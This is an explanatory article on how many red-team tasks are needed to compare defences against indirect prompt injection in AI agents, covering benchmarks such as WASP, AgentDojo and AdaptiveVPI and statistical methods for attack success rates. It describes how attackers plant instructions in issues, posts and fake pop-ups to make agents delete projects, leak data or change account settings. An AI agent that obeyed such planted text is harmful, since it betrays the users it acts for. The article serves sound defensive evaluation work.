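# How many red-team tasks are needed to compare agent defences reliably

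## What a small agent security benchmark measures

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with tools that let it send e-mails, click through websites or pay bills for its user. It also reads text written by strangers, and an attacker can put instructions for the agent into that text. Researchers have proposed many defences against this. To compare them, they usually run an agent on a fixed set of test cases, with and without each defence, and count how often the attacker succeeds. The test cases and their scoring rules together are called a benchmark. Most of these benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred cases, and many use only a handful of websites. Researchers have not agreed on how many cases make such a comparison trustworthy. Defensible answers range from about a hundred to well over a thousand, and there are good arguments for counting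 something else instead, such as websites.

### Agents, injections and defences

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attributes the weakness to a lack of separation between instructions and data. An agent typically receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page or e-mail it has just opened as one combined input, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in data, such as a forum comment, that an agent may later read and obey. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent, and the user is innocent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes the separate problem of users who ask an agent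 for something harmful.

A *defence* is anything a developer adds to an agent to make these attacks fail. Some defences work outside the model, such as a detector that scans incoming text, a warning in the agent's prompt, or a rule on which actions the agent may take. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a rule. The system hides untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions, and once that model has looked at any of it, a human must approve consequential actions. Other defences change the model itself, through extra training to ignore instructions in the data it reads.

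### How a task is scored

The unit of measurement is the red-team task, or *task* for short. It combines one *user task*, the harmless job the user gives the agent, with one *attack goal*, what the attacker wants the agent to do, and one way of planting the injection. For example, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue (a bug report or request) in a software project, and an attacker has written into that issue an instruction to make the user's private profile public. After the agent stops, a script checks the profile setting. The attack succeeded if the profile is now public, even if the agent also posted the comment, and failed otherwise. The *attack success rate* is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeds.

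*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a check of this kind for every attack goal. Using another language model to judge the outcome would have been less work, but an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

An attack's measured success rate depends on what the benchmark counts as success. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) scored attacks twice, once for diverting the agent from the user task and once for reaching the attack goal. Attacks diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases, but the agent with that worst figure, which ran on OpenAI's o1 model, completed the attack goal on only 17% of the same tasks. Agents of that generation often lacked the skill to finish the harmful task once they had started it. Kolluri and colleagues also use WASP, but they count diversion as success, to be cautious. Either choice is reasonable,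 but the two kinds of rate can't be meaningfully compared in one ranking.

An attack can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with a defence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that the user tasks in WASP take one or two steps, while some of the attack goals take many. An agent may therefore resist an attack simply because carrying it out takes too much work. A low attack success rate means little without the rate for the same agent with no defence.

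A defence can also stop attacks by making the agent worse at the user's tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.3-70B that cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.7% to zero, but the training also cut the share of user tasks completed from 59.8% to 15.5%. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction it received, which was often the user's. Their final method avoids this problem. Because defences can fail this way, benchmarks report success on user tasks alongside the attack success rate.

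One execution of a task is a *run*. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. CAISI took five attack goals and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Many benchmarks, including AgentDojo, score a single run per task.

### Three benchmarks

WASP runs on working copies of two websites, GitLab (where programmers store and discuss code) and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker can write only what an ordinary member could, such as an issue, a post or a comment. Of the 21 attack goals, 12 are on GitLab, such as deleting the user's project or adding the attacker as an owner, and nine are on Reddit, such as changing the account's e-mail address. Each goal is combined with two user tasks (posting a comment, or leaving a reaction such as an upvote) and two injection formats (in the page's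 visible text, or inside a link). This gives 21 × 2 × 2 = 84 tasks, which Kolluri and colleagues break down into 48 on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

Seip and colleagues count 168 tasks in WASP, 96 on GitLab and 72 on Reddit, rather than 84. They count two phrasings of the instruction ("loose" and "specific") as separate tasks, which doubles every number without adding a website or an attack goal. The main WASP results use 84 as the denominator, so 84 is the right figure for interpreting them.

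AgentDojo has no websites to click through. It simulates four work settings, and the agent acts in them by calling tools such as "send e-mail" directly. Its builders combined every user task in a setting with every attack goal in the same setting. (They use the term "injection task" for an attack goal and "security test case" for the combination.) The first release had 97 user tasks, 27 attack goals and 629 tasks in all. It has grown since then, and all of the growth is in one setting:

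| Setting | User tasks | Attack goals, 2024 | Tasks, 2024 | Attack goals, later | Tasks, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (team chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

Part of the growth comes from CAISI, which wrote new Workspace attack goals about the mass theft of a user's data. The original benchmark has since added them, according to the US government's catalogue entry for CAISI's version, *agentdojo inspect*. The documentation page *AgentDojo*, in the British government's collection of evaluations, lists 14 attack goals for Workspace, compared with six in the 2024 paper. Pairing each of the eight extra goals with 40 user tasks adds 320 tasks, for a total of 949. That fits *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection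 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which reports "over 900 combinations". Versions also differ in small ways (the British page lists 20 user tasks for Slack, not 21), so AgentDojo rates in two papers may be based on different numbers of tasks.

Researchers also cut the benchmark down. *SecPO* (2026) uses all the tasks in the four settings when the attack is a fixed text. For *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker adjusts to the defence under test, it uses only 80 tasks: 48 from Workspace, 20 from Slack, 12 from Travel and none from Banking. The 20 Slack tasks combine five user tasks with four attack goals. The smaller set is probably meant to save compute, since an adaptive attack involves trying many candidate injections, each in a fresh copy of the environment.

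*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark designed to test defences against adaptive attacks on agents that look at web pages. Each attack is a pop-up that resembles an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but whose button serves the attacker. The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three attack goals (a file download, a login on the attacker's page, a granted permission) into 180 pages. It has one such set for agents that see only screenshots and another for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and input fields, which makes 360 pages in total. Zhang and colleagues ran each page three times, so every defence has 540 runs per agent type. They used page addresses, the agent's actions and the site's logs to score each run at three levels: whether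 the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with that page, and reached the attack goal.

Those 540 runs have little variety for their number. The starting text of each pop-up is the same on all ten websites. Each website has only one user task (on the BBC's site, summarising the day's news), so if attacks do badly on one site, the results can't show whether the site or the task is responsible. Adapting the attacks also takes many extra runs. For every page and every defence, a language model gets up to ten tries at rewriting the pop-up based on how the defence reacted, and one selected version then goes through the three scored runs. With 180 pages, that can mean 1,800 trial runs for a single defence and agent type before scoring begins, which helps explain why agent security benchmarks stay small.

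Zhang and colleagues tested detectors and action blockers by replaying recordings of the undefended agent and cutting each recording at the first alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm therefore gets exactly the undefended score on the same pages, with no chance differences between runs. A defence that changes the agent's prompt cannot be tested this way, because the agent has to run again and some outcomes will change by chance alone.

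### Five statistical terms

Suppose an attack succeeds on 25 of 84 tasks, or 30%. Another 84 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value it estimates. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for $p = 0.30$ and $n = 84$ comes to 0.05, or five percentage points. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. "Independent" means that the outcome of one task tells nothing about the outcome of another once the overall rate is known. For benchmarks that recombine the same few attack goals and websites, that is a strong assumption.

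A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured rate, here from roughly 20% to 40%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own 84 tasks and computed a range this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) reports such intervals with its results.

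The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the defence did nothing. Suppose ten tasks end differently with the defence than without it, eight of them in the defence's favour. Ten flips of a fair coin split eight to two or more unevenly, in either direction, 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. People often misread this as the probability that the defence is useless. That probability also depends on how plausible the defence was to begin with, which the p-value does not take into account.

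Researchers conventionally declare a difference real when the p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a useless defence that passes this test. If the test's assumptions hold, up to about one useless defence in 20 will pass.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. The usual target is 80%, which means missing one in five such differences. A power figure is meaningless without the size of the difference, because a benchmark that nearly always detects a fall from 30% to 5% may nearly always miss a fall from 30% to 25%. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power.

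### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the layout is that of WASP. A developer tests an agent on 84 tasks, 48 on GitLab and 36 on Reddit, first without a defence and then with one. The developer runs each task once in each condition, using the same injections. The attack succeeds on 25 tasks without the defence and on 13 with it.

Since both conditions use the same tasks, the developer can also make a *paired comparison*, which looks at what happened to each task in turn:

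| | Succeeds with the defence | Fails with the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the defence** | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| **Fails without the defence** | 5 | 54 | 59 |
| **Total** | 13 | 71 | 84 |

The defence made no difference to the outcome on 62 of the 84 tasks. The attack worked both with and without it on eight of these and failed both times on 54. The attack worked only without the defence on 17 tasks and only with it on the other five. The defence did not necessarily cause those five successes, because a second run without it might also have changed the outcome on a few tasks.

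The number of successful attacks falls more on Reddit, from 16 to 8 of 36 tasks, than on GitLab, from 9 to 5 of 48.

The attack success rate fell from 30% to 15% with the defence, and the developer wants to announce that the defence cuts successful attacks roughly in half. Does this fall show that the defence works?

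## The case for a thousand or more independent tasks

The fall from 30% to 15% in the running example is probably real, but 84 tasks are too few to estimate its size precisely. If the developer treats the two sets of results as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from roughly 2 to 27 percentage points. That range excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but it is consistent with a defence that does almost nothing and with one that stops nearly every attack. The experiment therefore can't support the claim that the defence cuts successful attacks roughly in half.

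On the view that comparisons need a thousand tasks or more, the developer should have worked out before the first run the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to ship the defence, and then collected enough tasks to detect it.

The smallest difference worth detecting can be very small. If one defence lets through 1% of attacks and another 0.5%, an attacker who gets 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the first and a 39% chance against the second. Across a million injected pages, the first defence would allow 5,000 more hijacked agents, and a company running agents at that scale would want to know about that difference.

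Using too few tasks also exaggerates the differences that reach statistical significance. With 84 tasks and a 30% baseline, a measured fall has to be at least about 13 points to be significant. A defence whose true effect is eight points will reach that threshold about one time in five, and whenever it does, the published figure will overstate the effect by more than half.

### The formula for two rates

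Let $p_1$ be the true attack success rate without the defence, $p_2$ the rate with it, and $n$ the number of tasks in each condition. Both measured rates have sampling error. For separate samples the squares of the two standard errors add up, so the standard error of the measured difference is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a change in either direction, declares a difference real when the measured value is more than $1.96s$ from zero. If the true difference is $\delta = p_1 - p_2$, measured differences scatter around $\delta$ in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above $\delta - 0.84s$. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly at the test's threshold, which means $\delta - 0.84s = 1.96s$, or $\delta = 2.80s$. Substituting for $s$ and solving for $n$ gives

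$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2},$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a fall from 40% to 20%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 and the denominator is 0.04, so $n$ is 78.5, or 79 tasks.

| Rate without the defence | Rate with it | Tasks per defence | Expected successes without it | Expected successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 79 | 32 | 16 |
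| 20% | 10% | 197 | 39 | 20 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 43 | 22 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 | 45 | 23 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 | 46 | 23 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 | 47 | 23 |

Every row describes a defence that halves the attack success rate, yet the last row needs almost sixty times as many tasks as the first. When the rates fall, the noise term in the numerator shrinks roughly in proportion to them, but the denominator shrinks with their square. Setting $p_2 = p_1/2$ in the formula makes this explicit:

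$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{6}{p_1} - 5\right).$$

At low rates, halving the starting rate therefore doubles the number of tasks needed. The last two columns make this more intuitive by showing that it takes about 47 successful attacks in one condition and 23 in the other to tell the two apart. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, collecting that many takes thousands of tasks.

The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable difference. With 84 tasks and a 30% baseline, this is about 17 percentage points, a fall from 30% to 13%. If the true fall were the 14 points that the developer measured, a repeat of the experiment would detect it only about 60% of the time.

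A benchmark's size also determines the lowest starting rate at which the benchmark can reliably detect a halving. That rate is 38% for the 84 tasks of WASP, 21% for the 180 pages of AdaptiveVPI, just under 5% for the 949 tasks in the later version of AgentDojo, and about 4.5% for a thousand tasks. So a thousand is roughly the right number for defences that start from a rate of around 5%, but too few for lower rates.

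These numbers apply to two separate samples of independent tasks, with one run per task. Using the same tasks in both conditions or running each task several times can lower them. Tasks that share a website or an attack goal raise them.

### A 35-point gap that missed

A small experiment can miss even a very large effect. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 scenarios and varied the tone of the injected instruction. Authoritative instructions succeeded in 12 scenarios (60%) and neutral ones in five (25%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The study compared attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing defences.

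Rashidi then put the two measured rates into the formula above. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes about 28 trials per condition. The experiment had 20, which gives a power of about 67%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because Fisher's test is stricter than the bell-curve approximation behind the formula. The usual correction raises the required number of trials per condition from 28 to about 36.

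The bigger problem with planning the next experiment this way is that the 35-point gap is itself a very rough estimate from 20 scenarios. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the experiment would need 95 trials per condition, and a researcher who ran 28 would probably miss the effect again. A small pilot doesn't reveal how big the true difference is, so advocates of large samples want researchers to start from the smallest difference they care about.

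### Tasks as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why benchmark scores have sampling error even when everyone runs the same fixed list of questions. He treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has written down, and the quantity of interest is the average score over that population. Miller writes about language model tests in general, such as sets of mathematics problems, but the idea carries over to red-team tasks because the developer wants to know how the defence handles attacks of this kind, not just these 84.

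Sampling error assumes that tasks are drawn at random. WASP uses 21 attack goals chosen by judgement, and no formula can measure how well those goals represent what real attackers want. The sampling error is therefore best read as a minimum, since that much uncertainty would remain even if the tasks had been drawn at random.

For two systems A and B that answer the same questions, Miller gives the required number of independent questions as

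$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% test with 80% power, and $\delta$ is again the smallest difference worth detecting. Each system has an underlying chance of success on each question, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two systems' chances varies across questions. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each system's result on a given question varies from run to run, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs.

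The formula separates two kinds of noise. Running each question more times shrinks the $\sigma^2$ terms towards zero but doesn't change $\omega^2$, whose effect shrinks only with more questions. A team that runs 84 tasks a hundred times each will know very precisely how the defence does on those tasks but will still be unsure how it would do on a different 84.

In his worked example, Miller assumes a difference of three percentage points, no run-to-run noise and $\omega^2 = 1/9$. These values require 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

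The 1/9 contains a slip. Miller derives it from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 1/12 for each system, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems, which makes the covariance 1/24. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With that value the formula gives 727 questions, not 969. (A correlation of one third would produce his 1/9.)

For agent security, the example's assumption of no run-to-run noise matters more. That assumption makes sense when a researcher can read off the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, but an agent task ends in success or failure, usually after a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller uses a run-to-run variance of 1/6 per system for pass-or-fail scores. Adding that to the corrected example, with one run each, raises the requirement to about 3,600 questions.

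The recommendation of a thousand depends on the noise in the scores and on treating three points as the difference that matters, so it can't be applied unchanged in another field. A three-point drop is modest if attacks succeed half the time, but it eliminates most successful attacks if they succeed 4% of the time. The procedure can still be used in other fields. Miller suggests that the builders of a new test use the formula to decide how many questions to commission, and that people with an existing test work out its minimum detectable difference before deciding whether to run it.

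### Comparing two systems and certifying one

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to eight published safety suites. The suites are collections of prompts for a chat model, mostly harmful requests. Unlike agent benchmarks, they include no tools, websites or planted instructions. Kaur assumed that a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and that an improved model does so for 0.5%. She simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite and counted how often a test at the 5% significance level detected the improvement.

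| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power. That would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided test (the figure in the last row of the earlier table). At an assumed harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts.

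The suites at the two ends of the range fit the question badly, because XSTest's prompts are safe ones meant to catch models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this, and also that she assumed the 1% rate rather than measuring it on a particular model. Her calculation distinguishes the suites only by size, so the power figures for sizes of 250, 400, 520 and 2,100 apply equally to an agent benchmark with that many independent tasks and the same rates. The same one-sided calculation gives a power of about 35% for AgentDojo's 949 tasks. On WASP's 84 tasks, a 1% rate produces less than one successful attack on average, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

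Bounding one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that the model gets through 299 prompts without a harmful response is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. A clean result on 299 prompts is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough to provide it. Comparing two models at the same rate takes more than twelve times as many prompts for each model. Kaur concludes that a suite can be much too small to rank two models and still be large enough to certify one.

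The figures of 299 for certification and 3,679 for comparison exaggerate a real difference, because only the comparison figure is set to give 80% power. Certification requires zero failures in 299 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has only a 22% chance of achieving that. To pass 80% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 0.07%. Certification therefore takes few prompts for systems with failure rates far below the limit and many more for systems close to it.

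The need for thousands of tasks comes from ranking defences, but certification may be more useful to someone choosing one. A company that needs the attack success rate to be under 1% can test one candidate against that limit without knowing whether a rival is slightly better.

### Where current models stand

The low rows of the first table matter in practice because safeguards can now reduce attack success rates to well below 30%. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was tested in 129 browser environments. Without extra protection, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the rate fell to 0.5%.

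Other rates in developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, are now mostly in single digits. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, as of August 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 attempts. For attacks that adapt to the coding agent they target, with 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's card.

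The table below applies the formula to some of these rates and gives the number of tasks needed in each condition to show that a new defence halves the rate.

| Model and test | Attack success rate | Tasks per defence to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 111 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.77% | 1,210 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, indirect injection | 2.94% | 1,563 |
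| Fable 5, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% | 1,643 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2,316 |
| Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | 9,380 |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | 11,447 |

The rows show how quickly benchmarks have become too small as defences have improved. About a hundred tasks were enough to study improvements to an unprotected browser agent, but the same agent with its safeguards on requires more than nine thousand. The rows can't be used to rank models, because the tests differ and some count single attempts while others allow several.

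Large improvements can be detected with few tasks. The effect of the safeguards on Opus 4.8, a drop from 31.5% to 0.5%, would show up on about 20. Detecting the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 takes 459 tasks per model. But separating Opus 5 from Mythos 5, at 2.0% and 2.6%, takes about 9,800, and separating Sol from Luna takes about 7,400. These figures are a reliable basis for choosing between those models only if the tests were that large.

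Repeated attempts at the same task are not a substitute for more tasks. Two hundred attempts at one coding scenario give a detailed picture of that scenario but little information about the next. Kaur makes a stricter version of this point about adaptive attacks, counting an expert's hundred probes as one trial if each is based on the reaction to the last. A second trial requires the expert to start again with no memory of the first campaign.

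The Decoder reports that Anthropic recorded zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. It is a good result for certification but useless as a baseline for further comparisons, since no defence can score below zero. A defence that cut the true rate from 2% to 0.2% would probably also record zero successful attacks, or very close to it.

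Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. At rates this low, "similarly" is a weak finding, because telling 2.0% from 1.5%, a reduction of a quarter, takes about 10,800 tasks per model.

### The cost of building tasks

The obvious objection is that building this many agent tasks is impractical. Adding a prompt to a prompt suite takes only a line of text, but each agent task also needs a working environment, a scoring script, and someone to check that all its parts work together.

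Running this many tasks can cost less than it seems. Rashidi ran 460 trials on two inexpensive models for less than 36 US cents, in about 25 minutes on one workstation. Agents that browse real websites with a leading model cost far more per run, but even at an illustrative price of a dollar a run, 2,316 tasks in two conditions would cost less than $5,000.

Rashidi's 460 trials all reuse the same 20 scenarios, which shows that writing a new scenario takes more effort than running an agent again. Recombining existing parts, as AgentDojo does, also takes little effort, but the formulas in this section use the number of independent tasks, and the 320 tasks made from eight new Workspace goals count as fewer than 320.

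Still, the cost of a task doesn't change how many a comparison needs. A developer who can afford only 84 should claim less, reporting that the experiment could detect a fall from 30% to 13% and leaving smaller differences undecided. Kaur compares this to medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they began to require trials with enough statistical power to support the claim, and the expense of trials didn't change what a small one could prove.

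A shared benchmark also spreads the cost of writing tasks over many users. Dozens of research groups can reuse it and pay only for their runs, whereas a group that tests one defence on its own tasks bears the whole cost for a single comparison. A thousand tasks is therefore a reasonable demand on benchmark builders, even where it would be too much to ask of each paper that proposes a defence.

The objection is strongest for adaptive attacks, which have to be adjusted to each defence. At AdaptiveVPI's rate of up to 13 runs per page, a thousand pages would take up to 13,000 runs for one defence and one type of agent, and none of the adjusted attacks carry over to the next defence. A team with a fixed budget then has to choose between many tasks with a weak attack and fewer tasks with a strong one. The sample-size formula can't be used to make that choice, because it treats the attack as fixed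 and includes only the error from having too few tasks.

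## The case that a hundred or so tasks can be enough

The figure of a thousand tasks comes from comparing similar defences at low attack success rates, with a separate set of tasks for each defence. In many experiments, though, the attacks often work on the undefended agent, the defence stops most of them, and the developer runs the same tasks with and without the defence. A hundred or so tasks can then be enough to show that the defence works.

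*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tests a defence built into the software around an agent's model. With 70 attack tasks in each of 15 settings, the defence reduces the attack success rate by a statistically significant amount in 13 of them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for chat models, compares two versions of each of 100 prompts for ten combinations of model and attack. In nine combinations, the attack success rates of the two versions differ by 24 to 63 percentage points, and every difference is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.00001). In the tenth, no attack succeeds with either version.

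The case for a small benchmark is that it gives a usable answer if the effect is large, both conditions use the same tasks, and the developer uses statistics that suit small samples. A hundred tasks are still too few to separate two defences that let through 2.0% and 2.6% of attacks.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results scatter around the true value in a bell curve. With few tasks, or a rate near zero, the scatter is lopsided because the number of successful attacks can't fall below zero.

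A second problem is that the standard error formula uses the measured rate in place of the unknown true rate. If a sample contains too few successful attacks, both the estimate and the standard error are too small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate.

If no attack succeeds on any of 84 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that no attack will ever work. When the true attack success rate is 2%, this happens 18% of the time, so a 95% interval misses the true rate at least 18% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With one, two or three successes, the lower end of the interval is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

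### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* fixes the standard error. For every candidate value of the true rate, it uses the standard error that this candidate would produce, and it keeps the candidate if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$, the candidates that survive run between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

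The extra $z^2$ terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero even when $\hat p$ is zero. With thousands of tasks these terms are negligible, so the formula is almost the same as the textbook one.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. If the attack succeeded on $s$ of $n$ tasks, the interval contains every rate for which the probability of $s$ or more successes and the probability of $s$ or fewer are both at least 2.5%. This guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is usually wider than it needs to be, because successes come in whole numbers and the probabilities rarely equal exactly 2.5%.

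A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the rate might be before anyone has seen the data. The usual choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $s$ successes on $n$ tasks, the updated distribution is

$$\text{Beta}(1 + s,\; 1 + n - s),$$

a standard curve whose percentiles any statistics package can compute. The interval is the middle 95% of that curve. Unlike a confidence interval, it does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided that the prior was reasonable.

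These are the 95% intervals for several possible results on 84 tasks:

| Successful attacks | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (30%) | 20.0 to 39.5% | 21.0 to 40.2% | 20.3 to 40.7% | 21.0 to 40.3% |
| 13 (15%) | 7.7 to 23.2% | 9.3 to 24.7% | 8.5 to 25.0% | 9.3 to 24.7% |
| 2 (2.4%) | −0.9 to 5.6% | 0.7 to 8.3% | 0.3 to 8.3% | 0.7 to 8.2% |
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 4.4% | 0 to 4.3% | 0.0 to 4.2% |

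The choice of method makes little difference for the two results in the running example, but it makes a large one for a defence that stops nearly every attack.

A better method of calculating the interval doesn't add information, though. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, uses 20 attacks for each model and notes that a 20% success rate on so few attacks has a Wilson interval of roughly 8% to 42%. That interval is valid but too wide to be very useful.

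### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They then computed each kind of interval for every benchmark and measured its *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation five times with different random numbers, and coverage barely changed.

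At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times, also did badly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

The setup favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same distribution that its prior assumes, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average over those rates. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with true rates from other distributions, including one centred on about 17%, which is closer to typical attack success rates. The Bayesian intervals were then somewhat too wide for small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and this problem faded as the samples grew.

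The problem is probably worse for good defences than the 92.5% figure suggests. Only one in 20 of the simulated rates was below 5%, where the textbook interval performs worst, as the 18% miss rate in the earlier example shows.

Comparisons of two models gave similar results. When the models answered separate sets of questions, the textbook interval for the difference fell far short of its stated coverage in small samples, while an interval based on Fisher's exact test was too wide. For models that answered the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew a true rate for each model and a correlation between their results. The correlation was usually positive, so both models tended to do badly on the same questions. All the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had poor coverage in small samples, but some of those samples had only three or ten questions, far fewer than any of the agent benchmarks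 discussed so far.

They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for a difference, ideally a version that accounts for the shared questions. They consider a simpler version that ignores the shared questions a reasonable substitute if that is too much trouble. For the running example, the simpler version puts the fall in the attack success rate between about 2 and 26 percentage points. It also gives a probability of roughly 99% that the defence lowers the rate, which a p-value can't provide. That probability depends on the prior, which here treats the defence as no less likely to raise the rate than to lower it.

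Statisticians disagree about when the textbook method becomes safe. Miller recommends it for language model tests in general, though he assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below a few hundred questions, but don't name an exact threshold because it would depend on the case. Their advice is the better default for agent security because attack success rates are often close to zero and the better intervals are quick to compute, taking at most 200 milliseconds in their tests.

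### What zero successes prove

The reasoning behind the 299 clean prompts in the previous section applies to any number of tasks. Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no successes on $n$ independent tasks at a true rate of $p$, equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no attack succeeds on 84 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 3.5%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a close approximation, here 3.6%. A developer with this result has good evidence that fewer than one attack in 28 works, but can't say that the defence stops every attack.

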